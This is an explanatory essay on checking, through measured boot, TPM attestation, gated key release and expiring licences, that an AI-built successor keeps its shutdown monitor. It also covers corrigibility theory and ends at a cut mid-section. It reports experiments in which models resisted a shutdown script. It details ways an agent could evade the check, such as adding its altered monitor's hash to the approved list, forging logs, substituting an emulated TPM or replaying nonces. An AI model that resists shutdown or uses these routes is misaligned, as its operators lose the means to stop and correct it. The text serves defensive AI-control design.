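# Measured boot and remote attestation as a check that a successor AI keeps its shutdown monitor

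## The successor problem and the basics of measured boot and attestation

Measured boot and remote attestation are used together to check which software a computer has started. In measured boot, the machine records a fingerprint of each piece of code before running it. In remote attestation, the machine sends a signed copy of that record to another computer, which compares it with a list of approved fingerprints. System administrators use these techniques to spot unauthorised changes in fleets of servers and to release encryption keys only to machines in a known state. The techniques might also help with AI safety. An AI system that builds its own replacement could build one that its operators cannot shut down, and the operators could use a fingerprint check to see whether the shutdown monitor is still there and unchanged. No one appears to have published a trial of this on a replacement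 built by an AI. The evidence comes from theory, ordinary servers and prototypes built for other purposes, so applying it to AI successors requires inference.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one of its servers. A small separate program, the shutdown monitor, runs beside the agent and halts it on receiving an authorised stop signal. The company asks the agent for a faster version of itself. The agent rewrites its own software, adds newly trained model weights, packs the result into a disk image and launches it on a second server. This new system is the agent's successor. The operators want the stop signal to halt the successor too, but it might not work. The agent may have left the monitor out because every performance test passed without it, or rewritten the monitor along with everything else.

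Parts of this case already exist. Anthropic says its Claude models write around 80% of the company's codebase, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*. In the same article, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check an agent's work in time.

### What a successor has to preserve

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the usual statement of the requirement in *Corrigibility* (2015). They studied an idealised agent with a shutdown button and asked what its utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, would need to be for the button to be safe. The function must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. While the button is unpressed, the agent should pursue its normal task. The function must also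 favour building sub-agents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands". Later work such as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps this successor condition.

Soares and colleagues could not satisfy it. They examined a method called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutting down. Write U_N for the score on the normal task and U_S for a score that rewards safe shutdown. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does. The correction f depends on the agent's earlier action a:

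f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction makes the two cases worth the same in expectation, so the agent will give up nothing to change the odds of a press. It also means U_S has no effect on any choice the agent makes beforehand. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. If making the machines obey the stop button takes any time or computing power, the agent will not do it, however severely U_S penalizes the omission. Their theorem covers only this construction. They note that another version of indifference avoids the failure but produces an agent that acts as though it held false beliefs.

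*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a design that meets the successor condition because it gives the agent an incentive to protect the reward function that encodes its shutdown behaviour. The proof depends on several assumptions about the agent and its surroundings, and on some physical safeguards. A follow-up paper found that an agent meeting every condition might still do some lobbying.

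Researchers also disagree about how much resistance to expect. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews what he considers the most comprehensive experiment, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In separate tests at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the behaviour. Thorstad considers this evidence far too little to support fears of catastrophe. The three models that resisted in the first experiment are now more than a year old and none was building a successor, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether an agent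 would pass its monitor on. Checking the monitor is worthwhile even if agents never resist, because a successor can lose its monitor through an ordinary mistake.

### Carey's shutdown module

Other research had suggested that a dedicated shutdown mechanism might be unnecessary. If an AI system is uncertain about what people value, it has a reason to follow an instruction to shut down, because the instruction is useful information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that the system can lose this reason when its programmers make a mistake.

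His argument uses a small game. A human knows a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the AI system does not know it. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so either 2 or −50. A safer action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error leads the system to believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, and it takes that action whatever the human advises. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of those, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game's expected value is negative.

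Adding a shutdown instruction helps if obedience to it is hard-coded, but not if the system weighs it like any other advice, because the faulty system then ignores it. With hard-coded obedience, the human can recommend the safe action first and shutdown second, and receives 1 when the system works and 0 when it does not, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the system can avoid the state in which the button works. Carey tried compensating the system for shutting down and found the result fragile. A slight penalty for avoiding the button was enough to stop the system from doing so, but a slight benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware, was enough to make it avoid the button. He noted that the same weakness would keep shutdown behaviour from passing to sub-agents.

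Carey concluded that designers should aim for a small, simple shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. Ideally, people could rigorously verify its code. The module must be able to override the system's actions. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such systems were feasible but did not build one.

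Carey wrote about incentives, not boot hardware, so applying measured boot to his module is an inference. If operators can detect a missing or altered module before they give a successor anything to work with, they depend less on the builder's incentive to keep it. The machine's design still has to give the module the power to override, because a fingerprint of the module doesn't show whether it can reach the successor's processes and network connections.

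Soares and colleagues had misgivings about restraints in general. They thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but lacks the means, because a system smarter than its designers might get around limits that had looked solid. Carey accepted that a shutdown button can work only if some part of the system does, but he argued that a last resort should not depend on the designers having got the goals, the beliefs and everything else right.

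There is a practical case for checking a successor's code instead of trusting the reasoning of the agent that built it. To trust the reasoning, the operators would need either to know that the agent's goals favour keeping the monitor, which is in doubt, or to have a proof that the successor behaves well. An agent that tries to prove the soundness of a successor that reasons as it does runs into known limits on what a formal system can prove about itself. The operators would also have to start again with each version. The agent core, meaning everything in the system that chooses actions, including the model weights, is very large and changes every time, whereas the monitor can be small and need not change. People can verify the monitor once and take its fingerprint. After that, a computer can compare fingerprints in moments, and nobody has to judge the builder's motives. The comparison shows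 only that the code is the same, so every successor inherits any flaw that the original verification missed.

### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value of fixed length that a hash function computes from data of any length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, or to find an input that produces a given output. If two copies of a monitor have the same hash, they are therefore identical for practical purposes. In this field, to "measure" code generally means to hash it and record the result.

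A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer creates it with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer signed that exact message.

Neither tool helps if the successor hashes its own monitor, because it could then report any value. Another component has to measure the monitor before it runs, and something else must have measured that component. This chain ends at a first piece of hardware or firmware that nothing else measures, called the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that sets standards in this area, defines roots of trust in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* specification (2019) as elements that must be trusted "because misbehavior is not detectable". The specification requires one root of trust to take the first measurements (normally the processor, running its first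 instructions after a reset), one to store them out of reach of other software, and one to sign reports of them. The group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) explains that a root of trust cannot produce meaningful evidence about itself, so a verifier has to rely on a statement from someone else, typically the manufacturer.

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores and signs the measurements. It is either a separate security chip or a protected function of the main processor, and software on the machine can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. The Trusted Computing Group consortium still revises the standard, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a new version from March 2026. A TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers, or PCRs, and relies on firmware and other software to send them. Nothing in the TPM ensures that those values are true, as Keylime's *Attestation Security*,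 the documentation of an attestation service, explains.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware can measure the code it loads there and sign the report, so the measuring does not depend on ordinary firmware the way it does with a TPM. Cloud companies use TEEs to run "confidential" virtual machines, whose memory the host computer cannot read. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that AI workloads pass data from the central processor to accelerator chips, so the protection has to extend along that path.

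### Secure boot, measured boot and remote attestation

Secure boot is a start-up process that refuses to run code without an approved signature. At each stage, the running software checks the signature on the next piece before handing over control. If the company in the example signs only its own monitor and keeps the signing key away from the agent, a server that requires this signature will not start an altered monitor. But an agent could still install an early release of the monitor with a known flaw. Keylime describes attackers who replaced a bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, with an earlier, vulnerable version. The firmware accepted it because the vendor's signature was still valid, and vendors cannot easily revoke signing keys without leaving many systems unable to boot.

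Measured boot by itself doesn't stop any code from running. Each stage hashes the next, sends the hash to the TPM, and then hands over control whether or not the code is approved. The consortium's stated philosophy is that a platform may enter any state, even an insecure one, but must report that state accurately. A server with only measured boot would therefore start a successor that had no monitor and accurately record the code it had loaded.

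That record is of little use until someone outside the machine can read and trust it, which is the purpose of remote attestation. A Trusted Computing Group presentation (2024) reproduces the definition of attestation from NIST, the US standards institute: the device provides a digital signature for measurements held securely in hardware, and the requester validates both the signature and the measurements. A TPM's signed report is called a quote. The TPM begins every quote with a special header and will not use its attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same header, so software on the machine cannot get a forged quote signed.

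The requester also sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the TPM includes in what it signs. Without the nonce, a successor could replay a genuine quote from when the approved monitor was running. The nonce shows only that the quote is new, and the software can change a second later, making the quote out of date.

### The register update

Start-up can involve a great many measurements, and a TPM has only a small amount of memory. It therefore folds each new measurement into a register that already holds the earlier ones:

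new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The TPM joins the measurement to the register's current contents, hashes the two together and overwrites the register with the result. The name for this operation is "extend". Let the register start at a known value R. The firmware measures the bootloader and gets b, the bootloader measures the monitor and gets m, and the agent core, which comes last, has the hash c. The register ends up holding

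H(H(H(R, b), m), c)

where H is the hash function. Swapping m and c gives a different number. The order matters to the operators because an agent core that loaded before the monitor had a chance to interfere with it.

Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers* that extending is a one-way operation, so software cannot remove a measurement. Suppose the agent altered the monitor and the bootloader recorded the altered monitor's hash. Any code that runs later can only extend the register further. To restore the approved value V, that code would need some x for which H(current value, x) = V, and finding it would mean running the hash function backwards. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then begins measuring again from the start of the boot chain. Because a TPM accepts extensions from any program, later code can still change an approved value to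 an unapproved one.

An altered bootloader could send the TPM the approved monitor's hash and then load something else. But the firmware will already have recorded the bootloader's own hash, which won't match the approved one. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the same sequence of measurements for read-only firmware, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel, and adds that the kernel could measure an application. A shutdown monitor would be measured somewhere in that sequence. Some processors can also begin a new chain of measurements on a running machine by measuring and protecting a portion of memory, which might suit a successor that starts without a reboot.

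The final register value depends on the agent core, which differs in every successor, so the operators cannot know the value in advance. The machine therefore also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. Whoever checks the quote recomputes the chain from the log, confirms that it ends at the signed register value, and can then examine the monitor's entry separately.

### Who reports, who judges and who acts

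Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The attester, here the second server, produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved components, and applies its owner's policy to reach a judgement. The relying party uses that judgement to decide what the attester may do. One computer can act as both verifier and relying party. If they are separate, the attester can get a signed result from the verifier and present it to the relying party, like a passport. Alternatively, the attester can give its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier, as an employer does with a background check. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), an IETF draft standard, allows the relying party to create the nonce instead of the verifier.

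According to the Trusted Computing Group's 2026 article, a software hash used as a reference value is meaningful only if it is tied to something like an audit. For a shutdown monitor, that audit would be the one-time verification Carey had in mind. The attestation verdict must also be used to grant or withhold something, according to the article, because logging results that nobody reads has no effect on security.

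Two of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues list resemble the company's situation. In one, a manufacturer protects its intellectual property by releasing a machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that passes attestation. Operators could likewise withhold a successor's weights or credentials until attestation verifies its monitor. The other is a watchdog timer in protected hardware, intended for devices that malware has taken over. It forces a reboot if it stops receiving fresh attestation results about the system's health.

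## A worked design: admitting a successor only if its monitor is unchanged

The company could combine these techniques into an admission procedure. A successor would get what it needs for its work only after the operators' computers had checked that its monitor was unchanged. All the parts are standard, but the combination is an illustration, not a published system.

### The admission procedure

Before any successor exists, people verify the monitor and record its hash as a reference value. They also approve one version of the server's firmware and one version of the operating-system kernel and record those hashes, because either component could interfere with the monitor. Each new successor then goes through the same steps:

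1. The agent builds the successor and packs it into a disk image with a copy of the monitor. The image holds the new model weights in encrypted form, and only the operators have the key.
2. The second server starts from this image. It measures the firmware, kernel, monitor and agent core in that order and extends the TPM's registers each time. It can measure the core while the weights are still encrypted, since any change to the encrypted file also changes the hash.
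3. The operators' verifier, which runs on a different machine, sends a nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The server returns this quote and its log of measurements.
5. The verifier checks that the signature comes from that server's TPM, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the firmware, kernel and monitor match the reference values.
6. If everything matches, a key broker (a server that stores secrets and hands them out under a fixed policy) releases the key to the weights, login credentials or network access. Otherwise it releases nothing.
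7. These permissions soon expire. The server must send a new quote to renew them, so a missing report has the same effect as a bad one.

The agent gains nothing by refusing to take part, because in the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a relying party treats a machine as non-compliant until it receives a result showing that the machine complies.

The monitor's hash has to cover its settings as well as its code. One setting would be the public key that the monitor uses to recognise an authorised stop signal. If that key were in an unmeasured file, the agent could replace it, and the monitor would ignore the operators' stop signals even though its code was unchanged. Ordinary firmware also measures both code and configuration. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents an open-source firmware project, the even-numbered registers that firmware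 uses record code and the odd-numbered ones record configuration. Firmware leaves out anything that varies between start-ups or identifies a single machine, such as clock readings, boot counts and serial numbers. The monitor's hash would have to leave out such data too, or no single reference value would fit every successor.

### A numerical example

A toy version of the register update shows what the verifier sees. Let

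h(v, w) = (7v + 3w + 5) mod 101

where v is the register's current value, w is the new measurement, and "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The register starts at 0. Suppose the firmware measures 12, the kernel 30, the approved monitor 44 and the agent core 9. The register then takes these values:

- h(0, 12) = 41
- h(41, 30) = 79
- h(79, 44) = 84
- h(84, 9) = 14

Suppose the agent alters the monitor, and the monitor's measurement becomes 45. In a separate case, the agent leaves the monitor alone and improves the core, and the core's measurement becomes 10.

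| Case | After firmware | After kernel | After monitor | After core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved monitor, core 9 | 41 | 79 | 84 | 14 |
| Altered monitor, core 9 | 41 | 79 | 87 | 35 |
| Approved monitor, core 10 | 41 | 79 | 84 | 17 |

The TPM keeps only the last number in each row. The operators want to reject the successor that produces 35 and admit the one that produces 17, but they can't tell from either number which component changed. Every successor has a new core, so a verifier that accepted only 14 would reject all of them, and one that also accepted other values could not detect an altered monitor.

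### Separating the core from the monitor

One solution is to give the core its own register. According to TianoCore, a typical TPM has 24 registers, with 0 to 7 for firmware and 8 to 15 for the operating system. In the toy example, the server could extend the firmware, kernel and monitor into a base register and the core into a core register, both starting at 0. The base register would hold 84 for any successor with the approved monitor, whatever its core. The core register would hold 32 for core 9 and 35 for core 10. Altering the monitor would change the base register to 87. The verifier can require 84 in the base register and either record the core register's value or check it against a list of cores the operators have tested.

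Splitting the registers loses some information about order. If the server started the core before the monitor, the two registers would still end at 84 and 32. But the kernel controls what loads and when, so the operators can approve only a kernel that always starts the monitor first. The base register then shows that the server loaded this kernel.

The other solution keeps a single register and relies on the event log. For the successor with core 10, the log lists 12, 30, 44 and 10. The verifier replays the calculation, gets 41, 79, 84 and 17, and confirms that the TPM signed 17. It can then require 12, 30 and 44 in the first three places and accept 10 as a new core. The log needs no protection of its own because, as the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains, the register values serve to validate it. If the agent altered the monitor and edited the log to show 44, the log would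 replay to 14, but the TPM would have signed 35.

The verifier has to check the whole sequence, not just search for the approved hash. A log of 12, 30, 45, 44 and 9 contains the approved monitor's hash, 44, but the 45 before it shows that an altered monitor ran first. And since a TPM accepts measurements from any program, the core could add 44 to the log without starting the monitor. Firmware guards against a similar problem by recording a separator just before it hands over to the operating system. An approved kernel could also record a separator just before it starts the core, and the verifier could then ignore any monitor entry after the separator.

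In practice, servers use several registers and a log together. A more important difference is that anyone can reverse the toy function, unlike a real one. If the successor has the altered monitor, its signed value is 35, and the agent needs a false log that lists the approved monitor and still replays to 35. It solves 7 × 84 + 3w + 5 = 35 (mod 101) and finds w = 16. A log of 12, 30, 44 and 16 passes because the successor's core is new, so the verifier has no known value to compare with 16. Separate registers would not help either. After the altered monitor has brought the base register to 87, extending it with 59 brings it back to 84. With SHA-256, nobody knows a shortcut for either trick, and trial and error would take around 2^256 attempts.

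Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small test of this kind of check. He extended a stand-in for a model's hash into a register of a software-emulated TPM. His verifier accepted the expected state with a fresh nonce, flagged a mismatch when he changed the model's entry, and rejected an old quote that he replayed. Sokolov wanted to detect a change of model, whereas the company wants to allow a new model and detect a change of monitor. The comparison works the same way in both cases, but the test shows only that the protocol runs, because an emulated TPM has no hardware root of trust.

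### Releasing keys only to the checked machine

In attestation-gated key release, the broker stores each secret with the measurements a machine must have to receive it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a network that rents out computing power on strangers' machines. The network's operator, Manifold Labs, prepares a disk image for a virtual machine and encrypts it with a random key. It calculates the measurement that the image's boot chain should produce and stores this with the key. When the virtual machine starts, a small program runs before the main operating system, obtains a quote from the processor and sends it to the broker. If an Intel service verifies the quote and the measurement matches, the broker releases the key and the machine unlocks its disk. If anyone has changed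 the firmware, kernel or another measured part, the disk stays encrypted and start-up halts.

The broker also has to make sure that only the machine behind the quote can read the key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE for virtual machines, explains a common method. The machine creates a temporary key pair and puts a hash of the public key into a 64-byte field of its attestation report. The hardware signs the report, including this field. If the broker encrypts its secret with that public key, it can be confident that only the attested machine will decrypt it, unless someone has forged or relayed the report. The same field can carry the verifier's nonce. In the company's design, the monitor or the kernel would have to hold the private key, since a core that held it could collect the secrets directly.

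Manifold Labs wanted to protect the software inside a virtual machine from the computer's owner. The company in the example distrusts the agent core, which runs in the same virtual machine as the monitor. The steps for releasing keys still apply, but the processor's barrier around the virtual machine does not separate the core from the monitor.

A further difficulty arises if the company starts successors on a server that is already running, because a TEE's report normally covers only what the machine loaded at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in packages called containers. Two groups of containers on the same server have the same attestation even if they run different programs, so either could obtain the other's secrets. Confidential AI's solution is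 to give each workload its own identity. Its broker withholds the key from a container that has the wrong image, or the right image but different launch arguments. Arguments would matter for a successor too, because the same software might accept one that turns the monitor off.

*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes the same company's architecture, in which software on each server compares the hash of every container image with a signed list and blocks any image not on the list. A workload must also pass attestation to get the certificate it needs to communicate with others in the cluster. Operators could use such a signed list to admit new cores one at a time.

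Withholding something from the successor works only if the agent cannot supply it. If the agent trained the successor's weights and kept an unencrypted copy, withholding the decryption key would achieve nothing. To prevent this, the company would have to run the training on a service that gives the agent only encrypted weights. It may be easier to withhold access to customer data, internal systems, the internet or accelerators, because the agent never owned them. A successor without any of these could still run on whatever ordinary hardware it could reach, but it could do much less.

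### Accelerators

Much of a large model's computation runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own firmware and memory. The quote from the server's main processor does not by itself show their state, so the accelerators must produce their own evidence, and the verifier must check that this evidence comes from the same machine as the quote.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes how this evidence works. The manufacturer fuses a secret into each GPU. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to a root certificate, checks the signature on the report, and compares each measurement with a list of allowed values. In the exchange that *EnclaveX* (2026)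 describes, software in the protected virtual machine first sends the GPU a nonce. The verifier later uses the driver and firmware versions in the report to fetch the right reference values from NVIDIA.

A GPU report of this kind shows that the chip is genuine, runs known firmware and has its confidential mode switched on, but it contains nothing about the shutdown monitor. The verifier therefore needs both the GPU report and the server's quote, and a link between them, because a successor could otherwise combine a valid quote from one server with a valid GPU report from another.

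Patidar and colleagues' software creates the link by collecting the GPU report first and embedding it in the user-data field of the processor's quote, so the processor's signature covers both. If the field is too small, as AMD's 64-byte field would be, software can embed a hash of the GPU report and send the full report separately. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general pattern as a composite device with a lead attester. Their example is a large network router in which one module gathers evidence from the others and passes it on.

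The processor signs whatever the software puts in that field without checking it, so the verifier is relying on the software that collected the GPU report. In the company's design, the kernel or the monitor, which the verifier has already checked, should collect the report, and the core should have no access to the field.

The connections between the chips also need protection. On the system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs and among the GPUs themselves. The GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified, so a successor that failed the check could not use those GPUs in confidential mode. The operators would still need to keep it off other accelerators that run without attestation.

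### Permissions that run out

A broker cannot take back a key after releasing it. By then the successor's weights are in memory in readable form, and the operators are relying on the stop signal again. Short-lived permissions give them another way to halt the system. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for controls on AI chips, argues that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. Someone who controls a device's incoming messages can block an order to stop, but if they block a renewal, the licence expires and the device stops anyway. The proposal addresses chip owners who disobey a regulator, but an agent core that controlled its server's network connection would be in a similar position.

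Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, built such a mechanism, called CIDER, for small internet-connected devices. It uses an authenticated watchdog timer, which resets the device when it reaches zero. Software on the device cannot stop the timer once it has started. To gain more time, the software requests a nonce from the timer and sends it to the administrator's server with an attestation of the device's firmware. If the server approves, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of extra seconds. The timer checks the signature and the nonce before adding the time. After a reset, the device starts only firmware that the server has approved, and downloads a replacement if necessary. In one version, the timer ran on a separate circuit board wired to the device's reset pin. Its logic took 200 lines of code, plus a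 cryptographic library of 3,600 lines, and its microcontroller cost less than $3 in bulk.

A successor's server could have a similar timer, though nobody appears to have tried one for this purpose. The agent core must not be able to interfere with the timer. In *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), Huber, Hristozov and colleagues moved the timer into a TEE on the device's own processor, which removed the need for the extra board but created new ways to disable the timer. Some low-power states stop the clock that drives it, so their design intercepts requests to enter those states. The design also restricts access to the timer and to storage.

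The limit could also be built into the accelerator. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small security circuits to each AI chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation it authorises. At zero, the circuit blocks an essential function such as addition or data routing. Because the circuits count operations, they don't need a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack, according to Birkholz and colleagues. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, but his paper describes only a design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related scheme in which a chip with an expired licence might slow down instead of stopping.

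A longer permission lets the successor keep working through longer network outages, but it also lets the successor run longer after the operators decide to stop it. Suppose each permission lasts L minutes, and every r minutes the server requests a new one to replace it. If the operators decide to refuse renewal just after granting one, the successor can run for up to L more minutes. If the network fails, it can keep working for at least L − r minutes. With L = 60 and r = 10, the operators may have to wait an hour for the successor to stop, and it can keep working through a 50-minute outage.

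The calculation changes if permissions accumulate, as they do in CIDER, where each ticket adds to the time left on the timer. A successor that started with an hour and gained another hour every ten minutes would have six hours left after running for one hour. The operators' server would need to cap the total time remaining.

Existing designs use very different periods. Patidar and colleagues require a fresh report about every 72 minutes, and Xu and colleagues suggest an initial period of perhaps a day for their timer. Petrie recommends licences that last days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection.

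Stopping whenever a report is missing can greatly reduce availability. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that attackers could easily disable devices by tampering with the tickets. Under a simulated network attack, devices using the later design, Lazarus, were available only 1.66% of the time. A redesign raised this to 99.95%, but that figure includes time in a reduced mode, in which the device does only the minimum needed to remain usable. The paper also found that an attack exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware could prevent recovery altogether, despite the original promise of unconditional recovery. The company could copy the reduced mode by having the server preserve its data during an outage while the agent core stays off.

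A successor whose credentials expire loses access to the company's systems but can continue to compute with weights already in memory. If a watchdog timer expires, it resets the server, which ends the computation and restarts the admission procedure. A company worried about a successor that ignores the stop signal would want both expiring credentials and a watchdog. Renewal alone does not detect every change, because a new quote may repeat the measurements from start-up and miss anything the core altered in memory later.

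### Custody of the reference values, keys and verifier

The agent that builds the successor must not control anything used to judge the successor. This is hard to arrange if the same agent maintains the company's software. For example, the list of approved hashes might be an ordinary file in a code repository that the agent edits every day.

Suppose the agent alters the monitor so that it measures 45, and adds 45 to the list. The server measures the altered monitor correctly, the TPM signs the result, and the verifier finds a match, all without any hardware failure. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the reference values or the verifier's policy defeats the process. The people who verified the monitor should therefore sign the list with a key that the agent cannot use, and the verifier should reject any list without their signature.

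Other keys need similar protection, including the TPM's attestation key. With a copy of it, the agent could sign any measurements it liked. TPMs make such keys hard to extract, but the agent might get the operators to trust a different key. According to Keylime, a TPM's certificate does not identify the computer that contains it, and Keylime's own service does not check by default which machine is registering. The agent could set up an emulated TPM like Sokolov's, whose keys it could read, and register it as the second server's. The operators can prevent this by keeping their own inventory of which TPM belongs to which machine and accepting quotes only from those TPMs.

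An agent that obtained the key that signs renewals could grant its successor unlimited time. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the equivalent key in his chip design. He also recommends keeping backups in different places, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. The key that authorises the stop signal also needs backups, because if the agent destroyed the only copy, nobody could trigger the monitor even though it was intact.

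An agent that controlled the verifier could make it approve everything. Controlling only the nonces would still allow a less obvious attack. The agent could choose a nonce in advance, start the server with the approved monitor and obtain a signed quote containing that nonce. It could then restart the server with an altered monitor, have the verifier send the same nonce and return the stored quote. The signature, nonce and measurements would all be correct.

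One way to protect the verifier is to attest it as well. Asad and colleagues run theirs in a TEE so that others can check its code before relying on it. That would expose altered software, but someone still has to check the verifier and approve its policy. Sokolov writes that attestation moves the question of trust, and here it moves to the hardware vendor and the verifier's independence. In their watchdog designs, Xu and colleagues assume that the administrator's server is secure, as do Huber and colleagues. That assumption is reasonable for a company managing thermostats but harder to justify when a company's AI agent has access to most of its servers.

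The agent can still do a lot of the surrounding work. In Asad and colleagues' architecture, the systems that store encrypted data and decide where programs run are outside the trusted area. If these systems misbehave, they can interrupt the service, but they cannot obtain its secrets or get an unapproved program past the check. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* does not guarantee availability either, because whoever runs the infrastructure can always shut a workload down. That is a weakness for most customers, but it is useful to the company because its staff can still cut the power to the second server, whatever the software there is doing.

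Custody also matters when the monitor needs an update. The agent may propose a fix, but people have to verify the new version before signing its hash into the list. They also have to remove the old hash once the running successors have switched over. Until they do, an agent could install the flawed monitor in a new successor and pass the check.

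## Theory: what can be proved about shutdown across successors

In the company's procedure, people verify the monitor once and computers compare hashes from then on. If the agent could instead prove, before launching a successor, that the successor would obey the stop signal, it could improve the monitor as well as the core, and nobody would have to maintain a list of approved hashes. Researchers have worked on such proofs for more than a decade and have run into a difficulty that the hash comparison avoids.

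### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The successor would be exactly as careful as its builder, but building it is also an action, so the agent first needs a proof in T that building it is safe.

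The agent can't go through the successor's future actions one by one, especially if the successor is more intelligent. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat reliable reasoning about smarter future versions as a research problem in its own right. The agent has to argue in general terms:

- The successor will take an action only if T contains a proof that the action is safe.
- If T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
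- Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can confirm the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line causes the trouble, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the statement "T contains a proof of φ", and T ⊢ φ for the fact that it does. Löb's theorem is:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The agent wants to prove this for every safety claim its successor might prove, including claims the agent has not examined. If T could prove it for all statements, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem T would then prove that 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

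The agent could give its successor a weaker system that T can show to be sound. The successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Attempts to loosen the requirement can go wrong in the opposite direction. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies one model in which naive approaches either stop an agent from justifying obviously safe rewrites or let it put off an important task forever, because every version can prove that a later version will do it.

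Researchers no longer agree that the Löbian obstacle matters much. It applies to agents that insist on formal proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and looked less contrived. Even so, a probabilistic agent would vouch for its successor based on its own beliefs and goals, which the operators cannot easily inspect.

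### Comparing code instead of trusting proofs

A toy problem in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how the rule for accepting successors matters. A program wins by saying yes to chocolate, and must also decide which other programs to accept as successors. A rule that accepts only exact copies is too sensitive to implementation details. A program that accepts any program it can prove to be a winner rejects even a copy of itself, for the kind of reason just described. A third rule accepts a program Y if there is a proof that "if I am a winner, Y is a winner". A program using this rule accepts copies of itself, but also accepts every loser.

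A hash check is close to the exact-copy rule and has the same drawback. If someone recompiles the monitor with a different compiler, its hash will probably change and the verifier will reject it, even though the monitor behaves as before. The company can tolerate this because it does not apply the rule to the core.

The check also removes the need for the troublesome second line of the agent's argument, since nobody has to believe something just because a future reasoner will have proved it. The people who verify the monitor still have to trust their own proof methods, but only once and from outside.

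This leaves almost everything about the core unproved. A matching monitor is no evidence that the new core has acceptable goals, will do its work properly, or will do no harm before somebody decides to stop it. The operators still have to notice a problem and send the shutdown signal in time.

### Successors that inherit their values

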